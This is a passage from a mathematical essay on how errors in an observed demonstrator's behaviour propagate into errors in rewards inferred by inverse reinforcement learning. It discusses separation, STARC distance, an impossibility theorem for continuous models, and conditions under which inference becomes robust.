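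A natural remedy is to let the learner choose the reward whose policy is nearest to the observed one. Suppose the observed policy π is within δ of f(R*), and the learner picks R_h so that f(R_h) is as close to π as possible. Then f(R_h) is at least as close to π as f(R*) is, so it is also within δ. By the triangle inequality,

d_Π(f(R_h), f(R*)) ≤ d_Π(f(R_h), π) + d_Π(π, f(R*)) ≤ 2δ

To guarantee an error of at most ε, the learner therefore needs f to be ε/2δ-separating. Separation at δ is no longer enough.

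In the two-reward example, the policies of (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0) are 0.22 apart, so the model is separating at δ = 0.2. Suppose a demonstrator who wants (1, 0, −1) is observed to act with probabilities 0.665, 0.165 and 0.170. This behaviour is 0.113 from the policy the model predicts for (1, 0, −1) but 0.106 from the policy for (1, −1, 0), so the learner picks the wrong reward. The learner is sure to pick the right one only when the error is smaller than half the gap between the two policies.

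No learner can avoid this problem entirely. If two rewards are more than ε apart and their policies are within 2δ of each other, the policy halfway between those policies is within δ of both. Whatever reward a learner infers from this midpoint policy, the error could be more than ε/2.

Under the Boltzmann-rational model with all rewards admissible, a policy that gives some action probability 0 has no nearest producible policy, because the learner can always get closer by lowering that action's reward further. In practice the learner has to stop at some policy, and if that policy's distance is within η of the infimum, the learner needs separation at 2δ + η.

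This version of robustness also removes the vacuous case. A learner that assumes optimality can now return a reward for the action probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), because the nearest policy consistent with its assumption is (1, 0, 0), at a distance of 0.024. But it may return any reward that makes the first action best, so its error can still be almost 0.87.

### Which distance between policies

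The theorem holds for any distance between policies. Skalse and Abate mention three options: comparing the policies' action probabilities, how often they visit each state and take each action there, or their probability distributions over whole trajectories. The choice can affect whether two policies count as close, for example when they differ only in a rarely visited state.

An operator watching a machine can either wait or reset it at each step. An alarm is sounding at each step with probability 0.001, regardless of the operator's earlier actions. Under R₁, waiting always has reward ½ and resetting always has reward −½. R₂ is the same except that the two values are swapped during an alarm. The STARC distance between R₁ and R₂ is 0.71 because it weights the alarm and no-alarm states equally here. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, an operator with either reward waits with probability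 0.73 when there is no alarm. During an alarm, this probability is still 0.73 under R₁ but drops to 0.27 under R₂.

To compare frequencies, we need the share of discounted time that a policy spends in state s:

d(s) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ 1{S_t = s}]

where 1{S_t = s} is 1 if the agent is in state s at time t and 0 otherwise. Multiplying d(s) by π(a|s) gives the frequency of each state and action. For trajectories, we can use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event.

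| What we compare | Distance between the two operators |
|---|---|
| Action probabilities | 0.65 |
| State-action frequencies | 0.00065 |
| Trajectories of 100 steps | 0.044 |
| Trajectories of 10,000 steps | 0.86 |

Suppose R₁ and R₂ are the only admissible rewards, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. The model is separating when we compare action probabilities or trajectories, but not when we compare frequencies, so a change of less than 0.001 in the frequencies can make the learner mistake one operator for the other. The distance between trajectories depends on how long we watch, since a longer record contains more alarms.

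Two policies aren't always closer in visit frequencies than in action probabilities. Suppose an agent permanently leaves a room with probability 0.001 at each step under one policy and 0.01 under another. The Euclidean distance between their action probabilities in the room is 0.013, but with γ = 0.99 the share of discounted time spent there falls from 91% to 50%.

Skalse and Abate also suggest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It doesn't meet their definition of a distance, because it is not symmetric and violates the triangle inequality. The equivalence theorem still holds, because its proof can change the policy for R₁ alone instead of swapping two policies. The nearest-policy argument depends on the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply to KL divergence.

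Whether to compare action probabilities or frequencies depends on where the error comes from. If a demonstrator slips 3% of the time in every state, the action probabilities are slightly wrong everywhere, so comparing them makes sense. With sampling error, estimates of the action probabilities can be far off in rare states. A record of 1,000 steps contains one alarm on average, so a learner can estimate the frequencies from it quite accurately but can learn almost nothing about what the operator does during alarms. A guarantee for policies whose action probabilities are within 0.01 is little use to a learner that cannot estimate those probabilities to within 0.5.

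One response is to give rare states little weight in the reward error too. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, weight both the KL divergence between policies and the squared error in the reward by how often the expert visits each state. For the two operators, the weighted divergence is about 0.0005 and the weighted squared difference between the rewards is 0.001, so a small policy error now goes with a small reward error. This weighting is reasonable if nothing about the machine will change. Someone who acts on R₂ when R₁ is the true reward does the wrong thing only during alarms, and loses 0.1% of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns.

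If the machine wears out and the alarm sounds half the time, the loss from the same mistake is half that gap. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) study this kind of change in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When a city closes a train line, for example, commuters end up on routes they seldom used before, and a planner needs to know their preferences there to predict their choices. The researchers therefore weight policy errors by how often agents visit each state in the new environment.

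They also point out that a noisier demonstrator visits more states, but its choices in each state reveal less about its preferences. To address this, they pool demonstrations from many agents whose policies share a common structure. They prove that this can recover an agent's reward even in states where nobody has observed that agent, if the other agents' visits provide enough information about the shared structure.

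## Why the standard models fail when every reward is allowed

If we know nothing about the reward in advance, the admissible set must contain every reward function. In that case, none of the three standard models is separating, with one tiny exception. An optimal demonstrator can behave identically under very different rewards. A noisy demonstrator behaves differently whenever two rewards rank policies differently, but the difference can be too small to detect.

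### The optimality model has too few policies

Under the optimality model, the set of optimal actions in each state determines the policy. With |A| actions, each state has 2^|A| − 1 possible sets of optimal actions, so |S| states give (2^|A| − 1)^|S| policies. That is 7 policies for one state and three actions, and about 577 billion for ten states and four actions.

There are infinitely many possible rankings of policies. For example, an agent with reward (1, x, 0), where x is between 0 and 1, is indifferent between always taking the second action and taking the first with probability x and the third with probability 1 − x. Each x therefore gives a different ranking, but the optimal policy is always to take the first action.

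Skalse and Abate use this mismatch to prove that some policy must be optimal for rewards that rank policies differently. For any small enough ε, the optimality model therefore fails the requirement of accuracy under the correct model, so it is not ε-robust to misspecification with any g. The exception is an environment with one state and two actions, which has only three rankings (the first action is better, the second is better, or they are equal), each with its own policy.

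The counting argument doesn't show how far apart two rewards with the same policy can be. Skalse and Abate expect the largest distance to be "quite large" in most environments but do not calculate it. With one state and three actions, the limit for such rewards is about 0.87, and the rewards (1, 0.99, −1.99) and (1, −1.99, 0.99) are already 0.86 apart. Demonstrators with either reward always take the first action. If that action became unavailable, someone who relied on the second reward when the first was true would take the third action instead of the second. They would lose 2.98 per step, almost the full 2.99 difference between the best and worst actions.

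More actions make the problem worse. Suppose a diner always orders the same dish from a menu of eleven. Five of the other dishes may be almost as good to the diner and the remaining five much worse, or the two groups may be swapped. These two possible rewards are almost 0.96 apart. For any odd number n of actions, the same construction gives a distance of almost √(n/(n + 1)).

Ties are more informative. If a demonstrator with three actions splits its choices equally between the first two, both must be better than the third, and the canonical reward must be a positive multiple of (1, 1, −2). But a tie occurs only when two values are exactly equal, so the slightest change in either one breaks it.

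A small change in reward can completely change the optimal policy when two actions are nearly tied. The rewards (1, 0.99, −1.99) and (0.99, 1, −1.99) are 0.003 apart, but their optimal policies are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are as far apart as two policies can be in a one-state environment. Separation allows similar rewards to produce different policies, so this example does not violate it. But a large change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a large change in wants. A demonstrator who switches completely from the first action to the second may have changed their valuation of each by only 0.01.

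### One slip in a hundred

So far, we have assumed that an optimal demonstrator chooses between tied optimal actions with equal probability. Other work, such as *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), allows any probabilities for these actions.

Suppose a demonstrator with the reward (1, 0, −1) takes the first action 99 times and then takes the third by accident. A learner that treats every observed action as optimal infers that the first and third actions are equally good and that the second is no better. The only nontrivial canonical rewards that fit are positive multiples of (1, −2, 1), which rank the demonstrator's worst action as tied for best and the second action as worst. Their STARC distance from the true reward is 0.71. If the demonstrator also takes the second action once, only trivial rewards fit, and the learner infers that the demonstrator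 is indifferent between the three actions.

More data makes this more likely. If the demonstrator takes each of the two wrong actions 0.5% of the time, the chance that both appear is 5% in 50 choices and 99% in 1,000.

An error bound in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which extends an earlier single-agent result to several agents, shows the same effect. For any reward r that fits the expert's true policy π_E, there is a reward r̂ that fits the estimated policy π̂_E and satisfies

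|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ ζ · 1{π_E(a|s) = 0} · 1{π̂_E(a|s) > 0} + γ Σ |V(s′)(P(s′|s, a) − P̂(s′|s, a))|

The last term comes from errors in the estimated transition probabilities P̂. In the first term, ζ is how far action a falls short of the best action under r. This term applies in full if the expert never takes the action but the estimated policy includes it, and is zero otherwise. For the third action in the example, ζ is 2, so the bound is 2 whether the estimated policy takes that action with probability 0.01 or 0.0001.

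*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the set of rewards that fit an expert's behaviour changes at most in proportion to a certain distance between inference problems. This doesn't guarantee that rare slips have a small effect, because the distance depends on which actions the expert takes, not how often.

### The same instability in inverse linear programming

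Operations researchers face a similar problem. A linear programme minimises a weighted sum of several quantities, subject to linear constraints. Inverse linear programming infers the weights from decisions people have made. Shahmoradi and Lee (2019) showed in *Quantile Inverse Optimization* that small changes in the decisions can completely change the inferred weights.

Their example has two quantities, each between 0 and 2.5, which we can think of as daily portions of two foods. On four days a person eats (2, 2.3), (2.2, 2.3), (2.2, 2) and (2, 2). The standard method picks the weights for which the observations need the smallest total adjustment to all become optimal. It measures each adjustment by the larger of the changes in the two quantities.

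| What the person wants | Total adjustment, original data | Total adjustment, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Only the second food | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Only the first food | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Both foods | 1.8 | 1.9 |

In the shifted data, the second day is (2.3, 2.2) instead of (2.2, 2.3), and the third is (2.3, 1.9) instead of (2.2, 2). No quantity has changed by more than 0.1, but the method now infers that the person cares only about the first food instead of only the second.

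The cause is much the same as in the optimality model. The feasible region has finitely many sides, and the standard method can always find a best answer that points straight at one of them. As the data change, this answer stays the same for a while and then jumps. Shahmoradi and Lee note that if 10% of the records are errors far from the rest, those errors can pull the answer away from the one the other 90% support, however large the dataset is.

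They measure stability by the smallest shift in the data that makes a method lose all its original answers, but a method can be stable by this measure without being informative. Setting all the weights to zero, for example, would be perfectly stable because it makes every decision optimal, but it would be useless for predicting anything. A learner that always returned a trivial reward would have the same problem.

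Shahmoradi and Lee's method requires only a chosen share of the observations to be within a chosen tolerance of optimal. With a share of three quarters and a tolerance of 0.5, the hypothesis that the person wants both foods meets this requirement before and after the shift. But the result is vaguer, because it doesn't show how much the person values one food relative to the other.

### No continuous model is separating

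The two noisy models are continuous, so they avoid these jumps. But continuity creates a problem of its own. Skalse and Abate proved the following theorem:

If every reward is allowed and we measure reward error by the STARC distance, no continuous model is ε/δ-separating for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0.

The distance between policies can be Euclidean distance, or any other distance that becomes small whenever Euclidean distance does.

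To prove it, take any non-trivial reward R and a small positive number t. The rewards tR and −tR rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1 however small t is. As t shrinks, both rewards approach the zero reward, and because f is continuous, the policies f(tR) and f(−tR) both approach f(0). For small enough t, the policies are therefore less than δ apart even though the rewards are more than ε apart, which separation rules out.

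The Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models are not ε-robust to δ-perturbation for any ε below 1, however small δ is. This follows from the equivalence between separation and robustness. No stronger negative result of this kind is possible, because the STARC distance never exceeds 1.

With one state and two actions, the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 gives these figures:

| Reward | Probability of first action | Same probability under the opposite reward | Distance between policies | STARC distance |
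|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.08 | 1 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.14 | 1 |
| (0.01, −0.01) | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.014 | 1 |
| (0.001, −0.001) | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 0.0014 | 1 |

A demonstrator with the reward (0.01, −0.01) should take the first action 50.5% of the time. If a slight bias reduces this to 49.5%, the learner infers (−0.01, 0.01), which is the opposite preference. The same error can occur without any bias, because an unbiased demonstrator making 100 choices has a 42% chance of taking the second action more often than the first.

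A more reliable demonstrator does not solve the problem. With β = 100, the reward (0.01, −0.01) gives a clear preference of 0.881 to 0.119, but (0.0001, −0.0001) gives 0.505 to 0.495. Comparing long trajectories instead of single choices does not solve it either. Over 10,000 choices with β = 1, the total variation distance between a demonstrator with reward (0.01, −0.01) and one with the opposite reward is 0.68, but for (0.0001, −0.0001) and its opposite it is only 0.008.

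The optimality model has no trouble with any of these pairs, because an optimal demonstrator always takes the better action, however small its advantage.

### Large rewards with little at stake

Skalse and Abate show that excluding rewards close to zero, either by setting a minimum length or by scaling every reward to the same length, doesn't solve the problem. The stronger version of their theorem has the same conclusion but requires only that the admissible set include every reward of some fixed Euclidean length c.

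The proof hides a tiny canonical reward inside a large trivial one. Let R be a non-trivial reward with no trivial part, so that it is its own canonical reward, and let T be a trivial reward of length 1. For a small positive t, define

R₁ = kT + tR and R₂ = kT − tR, where k = √(c² − t²‖R‖²)

R is at right angles to every trivial reward, so by Pythagoras' theorem both R₁ and R₂ have length c and are admissible. Removing their trivial parts leaves tR and −tR, so the STARC distance between R₁ and R₂ is 1, while the Euclidean distance is 2t‖R‖. As t shrinks, both rewards approach cT. Since f is continuous, both policies approach f(cT), so they are within δ of each other once t is small enough.

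With two actions and c = 1, we can take T = (0.707, 0.707) and tR = (0.01, −0.01). This gives

R₁ = (0.717, 0.697) and R₂ = (0.697, 0.717)

R₁ and R₂ both have length 1, but the probabilities are again 0.505 and 0.495 for R₁, and the reverse for R₂. The rewards may be large, but they hardly depend on which action the agent chooses.

With more states, a large trivial part can be harder to spot because it need not be a constant. In the earlier example of an agent that moves between home and work, the shaping rewards were 9, −10, −1 and 0. As a vector, they have a length of 13.5, yet they have no effect on which policy is better. If we added a tiny non-trivial reward to them, the total would look like strong preferences, but the agent would be almost indifferent between policies.

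Skalse and Abate's conclusion that their theorem "applies very widely" is true of the models and reward sets it covers. But every pair of rewards in either proof has a tiny canonical reward, so the stronger version extends the result to larger rewards but not to demonstrators with more at stake.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a continuous model and a rich set of admissible rewards. It also measures error relative to what is at stake and counts a single bad pair of rewards as a failure. Each of these premises can be disputed.

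The proofs use continuity only at a trivial reward, where the agent is indifferent between all policies. People may not behave continuously there. For example, someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may order tea every time. A model that jumps at indifference can be separating, as the optimality model is with one state and two actions.

The theorem still applies if the policy jumps somewhere other than at indifference. Suppose a person can't notice differences in value smaller than 0.05 and tosses a coin in those cases. The policy may jump when the difference reaches 0.05, but it is constant near indifference. The rewards (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.01) therefore give exactly the same policy, which is worse for the learner than if the two policies differed slightly.

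The objection to a rich reward set is that we usually know something about what people want. Skalse and Abate accept this in their longer article, where they call the theorem the "only exception" among their negative results because assumptions about the true reward could change it. The theorem's counterexamples need a demonstrator who is almost indifferent between all policies, whereas their results about wrong discount rates and transition probabilities apply whatever the true reward is.

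To exclude them, we have to set a minimum length for the canonical reward, since a minimum for the whole reward is not enough. The restriction must also be true of the demonstrator. The guarantee doesn't apply if we assume that a person has strong preferences when they are nearly indifferent.

Measuring error relative to the stakes invites the same objection as STARC's scaling step: getting a nearly indifferent agent's preferences backwards costs very little.

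The premise holds for every sound distance. Suppose someone switches from the best policy under tR to the worst, which is the best under −tR. The switch loses the whole gap between them. Soundness requires this loss to be at most U times the gap times the distance between tR and −tR, so that distance must be at least 1/U, however small t is. The theorem therefore holds for every sound and complete distance if we change the limit on ε from 1 to the smallest distance between opposite rewards.

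Results about the loss from a learnt policy can be much more favourable. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the size of the reward's parameters and assumes that the expert follows the maximum-entropy policy for a reward near the true one. The learnt reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from an estimation error. This is consistent with the theorem, because an agent can perform well without ranking all policies correctly. The result excludes experts who never choose at random, because the analysis uses the expert's randomness to identify the reward.

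The last premise, that one bad pair is enough, is reasonable for a guarantee but doesn't show how often the learner will go wrong. Suppose the policy error, measured by Euclidean distance, is at most 0.01. With two actions and β = 1, an error this size can reverse the inferred preference only if the true values differ by less than 0.03. If that difference comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability is about 2%. If the demonstrator faces ten such choices with independent differences, the probability that all ten differences are this small is less than one in 10¹⁶.

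These figures cover only complete reversals. A small policy error can also cause a serious, though less extreme, reward error when the demonstrator has clear preferences but very rarely takes some actions.

The learner also has some warning of a complete reversal. In the two-action case, a policy error of 0.01 cannot have reversed the preference if the observed probability of the first action is above 0.508. The pairs in the proofs all lead to behaviour that looks almost random, which gives the learner good reason to doubt the ranking it infers. Under the optimality model the learner gets no such warning, because the diner always orders the same dish, whichever five of the other dishes are almost as good.

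## How much reward error a given policy error causes

If we allow every reward function, no useful limit on the reward error holds for all demonstrators. But for two particular rewards, we can calculate a limit from the distance between their policies. This requires inverting the noisy models to get rewards from probabilities.

### Turning probabilities into rewards

Under the maximum causal entropy model, the denominator in the formula for the policy is exp(V_soft(s)/α), where V_soft(s) = α log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α) is the soft value of state s. Taking logarithms and multiplying by α gives

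α log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV_soft(S′)] − V_soft(s)

The right-hand side is the expected reward plus potential shaping with Φ = V_soft. So α log π, used as a reward, differs from R only by a trivial reward, and both have the same canonical reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a more general version. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward that depends only on the state and action has that policy as its maximum-entropy policy and v as its soft value function:

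R(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

If v is zero everywhere, the reward is α log π. The soft value of each state is then α log Σ π(a|s) = α log 1 = 0, which matches v.

A policy therefore gives no information about v. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) free ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The reward's other n numbers are the values of v. Skalse and Abate note that the space of canonical rewards also has n(k − 1) dimensions, even when rewards depend on the next state as well. Each policy that gives every action a positive probability corresponds to exactly one canonical reward.

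The Boltzmann-rational model has a similar inverse:

(log π(a|s) − max log π(a′|s))/β = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The maximum is over all actions a′. The right-hand side is the advantage of action a, which is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. It equals the expected reward plus shaping, this time with Φ = V*.

The two inverses are not interchangeable when there is more than one state. In the two rooms from earlier, the rewards are 1 and 1 in the first and 1 and 0 in the second. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the two actions in the first room equally often, and takes the better action in the second with probability 0.73. From this policy, the Boltzmann formula gives advantages of 0 and 0 in the first room, and 0 and −1 in the second. The maximum-entropy formula gives rewards of −0.69 and −0.69 in the first room, and −0.31 and −1.31 in the second. A learner that used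 the maximum-entropy formula would infer that the best action in the second room is worth 0.38 more than either action in the first, although all three have a reward of 1.

### The same inversion in econometrics

In 1993, Hotz and Miller showed that choice probabilities and the suitably normalised values of the options determine each other, and economists have inverted choice probabilities to recover these values since then. In these models, the agent always takes the best action, but its rewards include random shocks that the researcher does not see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as under maximum causal entropy.

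Bugni and Ura (2016), in *Inference in dynamic discrete choice problems under local misspecification*, studied how such estimates change when the model is slightly wrong. They considered a family of methods that use the observed choice probabilities to calculate the agent's expected future reward if it keeps choosing that way, then fit the reward parameters so that the predicted choices match the observed ones. A researcher can repeat the process using the new predictions. Each round imposes the wrong model more strictly, so one might expect the estimates to get worse.

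Bugni and Ura proved that the number of rounds makes no difference in large samples. Near the model's optimal choices, a small change in the agent's assumed future behaviour has no first-order effect on its predicted current choices. Extra rounds therefore neither reduce nor increase the error caused by a misspecified model.

The misspecification can bias the estimates and slow their convergence. They still converge to the true parameters, but only because Bugni and Ura assume that the model's error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. If the error stays fixed, we need to know how much it can change the inferred reward.

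### From policy error to reward error

Suppose the maximum causal entropy model gives the policies π₁ and π₂ for the non-trivial rewards R₁ and R₂. Let D be the Euclidean distance between these policies, and let p be the smallest action probability in either. We can bound the STARC distance between the rewards in four steps.

1. The slope of the logarithm between two positive numbers is at most 1 divided by the smaller number. The difference between log π₁(a|s) and log π₂(a|s) is therefore at most the difference between the probabilities divided by p, so log π₁ and log π₂ are at most D/p apart.
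2. A reward function has one entry for each transition, so α log π repeats each of its values |S| times, once for each next state. This multiplies distances by √|S|, and the rewards α log π₁ and α log π₂ are at most α√|S|D/p apart.
3. The canonical rewards c(R₁) and c(R₂) are the orthogonal projections of these two rewards. An orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector, so c(R₁) and c(R₂) are also at most α√|S|D/p apart.
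4. For two vectors x and y at an angle θ,

‖x − y‖² = (‖x‖ + ‖y‖)² sin²(θ/2) + (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² cos²(θ/2)

Dropping the last term gives sin(θ/2) ≤ ‖x − y‖/(‖x‖ + ‖y‖). The STARC distance is sin(θ/2) for the two canonical rewards, so

d(R₁, R₂) ≤ α√|S| · D / (p · (‖c(R₁)‖ + ‖c(R₂)‖))

If R₁ is the true reward and π₂ is the policy the learner sees, then R₂ is the reward the learner infers and D is the total policy error from all causes.

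The factor √|S| covers the worst case, where every next state is equally likely. If each action leads to only one state, redistribution can set the rewards for all other next states to zero, and the factor becomes 1. For the Boltzmann-rational model, 1/β replaces α. Subtracting the largest logarithm in each state can add error, which multiplies the bound by at most 1 + √|A|.

The closest published result is by Belomestny and colleagues. They also project the logarithm of an estimated policy, and they point out that the projection does not amplify the policy error. They do not scale the rewards to length one, and they weight errors by how often the expert visits each state and takes each action.

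Other rules for choosing one reward from the rewards that fit the observed behaviour can amplify the error. Economists often fix the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, at zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* analyses a broad class of such rules, and its error bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose doing nothing keeps the agent where it is, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the logarithm of the probability of doing nothing in state A is wrong by 0.1, the inferred soft value of A is wrong by 0.1/(1 − γ) = 1. The inferred reward for moving to A from another state then changes by 0.9. This extra error is all potential shaping, so it doesn't affect the STARC distance, but it could mislead someone who reads the individual rewards as measures of what the agent likes.

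Observing the agent in two environments can remove the shaping ambiguity, but the inferred reward may be unstable. Cao and colleagues note that its stability depends on how well conditioned a system of linear equations is. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that ends in either x or y. The probability of x is 0.80 in one environment and 0.81 in the other, and nothing else differs. The log-odds of gambling then differ by γ × 0.01 × (v(x) − v(y))/α between the environments. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in this difference changes the inferred v(x) − v(y) by 1.1. If the probabilities of x were 0.3 and 0.8, the same error would change it by only 0.02.

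### Near indifference and near determinism

The rewards t(1, 0, −1) and t(1, −1, 0) are 0.5 apart under STARC for every t > 0. With one state and α = 1, their policies differ only by a swap of the second and third probabilities. The bound is (eᵗ − 1)/(2t).

| t | Action probabilities for t(1, 0, −1) | Distance between policies | Bound on STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 0.045 | 0.53 |
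| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.219 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.993, 0.0067, 0.000045 | 0.009 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.99995, 0.000045, 0.000000002 | 0.00006 | 1,101 |

The distance between the policies peaks at only 0.219, when t is almost exactly 1. It shrinks as t rises or falls from there, but for a different reason in each direction.

When t is small, the agent is nearly indifferent, so all three probabilities are close to one third and its behaviour gives only a weak signal of its preferences. In the bound, the canonical rewards have small norms while p stays near one third. The bound is close to the true distance of 0.5.

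When t is large, the agent has strong preferences and almost always takes the first action. The two rewards disagree only about the other two actions, which the agent rarely takes, so the policies are almost identical. At t = 10, the agent takes the second action about once in 22,000 choices and the third about once in 485 million. As t grows, or as α falls, the agent approaches the optimality model, under which it never takes either of these actions.

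At t = 10 the bound is useless, since no STARC distance exceeds 1. The bound is loose only because the first step of the derivation replaces the difference between logarithms with the difference between probabilities divided by p. If we use the logarithms directly, the bound is exactly 0.5 for every t. But we then have to estimate the logarithms, which is hard when an action is rare.

The reward error can be small even when an action has a very small probability. The rewards (1, 0, −20) and (1, 0, −10) differ only in how bad the third action is, and the bound for them is again about 1,100. Their STARC distance is only 0.02, because the third action is far worse than the others under both rewards. Rare actions cause serious errors when the demonstrator's preferences among them make up a large part of the reward, as in the table.

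Changing α would not solve both problems, because the policy depends only on t/α. With α = 10, the policies for t = 10 would be 0.219 apart instead of 0.00006, but those for t = 0.1 would be 0.005 apart instead of 0.045. A guarantee that covers many possible demonstrators therefore needs a reward set that excludes both very small and very large values of t.

### Absolute and relative error

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) relates reward error to policy error for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The relationship depends on the curvature of the function that the learner minimises, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. When the estimated weights are close enough to the best-fitting weights, their squared error, scaled by this curvature, equals α times the KL divergence between the trajectory distributions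 of the two resulting policies, up to constant factors.

With one state, α = 1 and a separate weight for each action, the KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the reward error across the agent's choices. If the inferred reward is too high by x for the second action and too low by x for the third, this gives

KL ≈ ½x²(p₂ + p₃ − (p₂ − p₃)²)

where p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of those actions. At t = 1, the rewards in the table correspond to x = 1 (with the signs reversed), for which the formula gives 0.155. The exact divergence is also 0.155. The formula is less accurate for large errors, but it explains why errors about rarely chosen actions are hard to detect.

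If the divergence is 0.0005, x can be about 0.04 at t = 0.1 and about 0.06 at t = 1, which are about 40% and 6% of t. At t = 10, an error of 10 in both rewards, or 100% of t, produces a divergence of only 0.00045.

The absolute error is therefore small when the policy is nearly indifferent between actions, and the earlier objection to STARC's scaling applies. When the policy is nearly deterministic, the error is large in absolute terms too, so measuring it in the units of the reward does not help.

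Whether the second error matters depends on how we weight actions. Belomestny and colleagues prove that the squared reward error depends on the smallest action probability, p, only through a factor of log(1/p) + 2. For the smallest probability in the table, this factor is about 22, while the factor 1/p in the bound on STARC distance is about 485 million. Their factor is so much smaller because they give little weight to actions the expert rarely takes. With their weighting, the squared error from confusing the two reward functions at t = 10 is about 0.0045, although two of the three reward values are wrong by 10.

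As with the operators and the alarm, this weighting is a poor guide if circumstances may change, for instance by the first action becoming unavailable.

### Which mistakes cause the damage

Reward error depends on the kind of policy error as well as its size. For example, a demonstrator whose reward is t(1, 0, −1) might choose at random 1% of the time, or might have a bias that moves 0.02 of the probability from the second action to the third. The learner assumes maximum causal entropy in both cases.

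| t | STARC error from 1% random choices | STARC error from a shift of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.17 | not possible |
| 10 | 0.26 | not possible |

Random choices cause little reward error when the agent is nearly indifferent between its options. They bring the choice probabilities closer together, but they don't change their order and hardly change the relative sizes of the gaps. The learner therefore infers weaker preferences in roughly the right proportions, and STARC ignores the overall strength of preferences.

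When the policy is nearly deterministic, the same random choices obscure the agent's deliberate choices among the worse actions. At t = 5 they raise the probability of the third action from 0.000045 to 0.0034, which reduces the inferred gap between the second and third actions from 5 to 1.1, although the policy moves by only 0.008. At t = 10 the learner infers that those two actions are almost equally bad, so the inferred reward is about halfway between t(1, 0, −1) and t(1, −1, 0).

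A systematic bias has the opposite pattern. At t = 0.1, shifting 0.02 of probability from the second action to the third makes the third more common, so the learner reverses their order. At t = 1, the same shift only narrows the gap between them. At t = 5 and t = 10, the shift is impossible because the second action has a probability below 0.02.

A common way to stabilise the logarithms is to raise very small probabilities to a fixed minimum, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests for estimated probabilities near zero. This prevents one badly estimated action from producing a very large negative reward, but it also discards the information in those probabilities. At t = 10, a minimum of 0.001 gives the second and third actions the same inferred reward of −6.9. Even if the learner knew the policy perfectly, the error would be 0.26, about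 the same as if the demonstrator had chosen at random 1% of the time.

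## Behavioural models that are robust

The impossibility theorem applies to continuous models when the admissible set contains every reward, or at least every reward of some fixed length. We can avoid it by admitting fewer rewards, which lets us keep a standard noisy model, or by giving up continuity at indifference, which lets us admit every reward.

### Limiting what is at stake

If we know that the canonical reward has a length between m and M, where m > 0 and M is finite, then the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models are separating for every ε > 0, with some δ > 0 that depends on ε.

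To prove this, we need to consider only canonical rewards, because both models give a reward and its canonical reward the same policy. Let K be the set of canonical rewards with lengths from m to M. K is closed and bounded in a finite-dimensional space, so it is compact, and every continuous function on it therefore has a minimum.

Now take all pairs of rewards in K that are at least ε apart under STARC. If there are none, any positive δ works, so suppose there is at least one. No reward in K has length zero, so the STARC distance is continuous on K, and these pairs also form a compact set. The distance between the two policies is a continuous function of the pair, so some pair (x, y) minimises it. If that minimum were zero, x and y would have the same policy, so they would differ only by a trivial reward and their STARC distance would be 0 instead of at least ε. The minimum is therefore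 positive, and any positive δ below it works.

This argument doesn't show how large δ is. Under maximum causal entropy, the earlier bound on reward error gives a usable value:

δ = 2mpε/(α√|S|)

where p is the smallest probability that any admissible reward gives to any action. With one state and three actions, we can also find the largest possible δ directly. For ε = 0.1 and β = 1 (or α = 1), it is as follows:

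| Lengths allowed | Largest δ |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.0064 |
| 0.01 to 2 | 0.00066 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.0023 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.000011 |

For comparison, the reward (1, 0, −1) has length 1.41. When the minimum is small, reducing it by a factor of ten reduces δ by about the same factor. Raising the maximum reduces δ far more, because the probabilities of the worse actions fall exponentially as preferences get stronger.

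If rewards can be scaled up without limit, no δ works for ε below 0.5. As t grows, the policies for the reward functions t(1, 0, −1) and t(1, −1, 0) converge, but the reward functions stay 0.5 apart.

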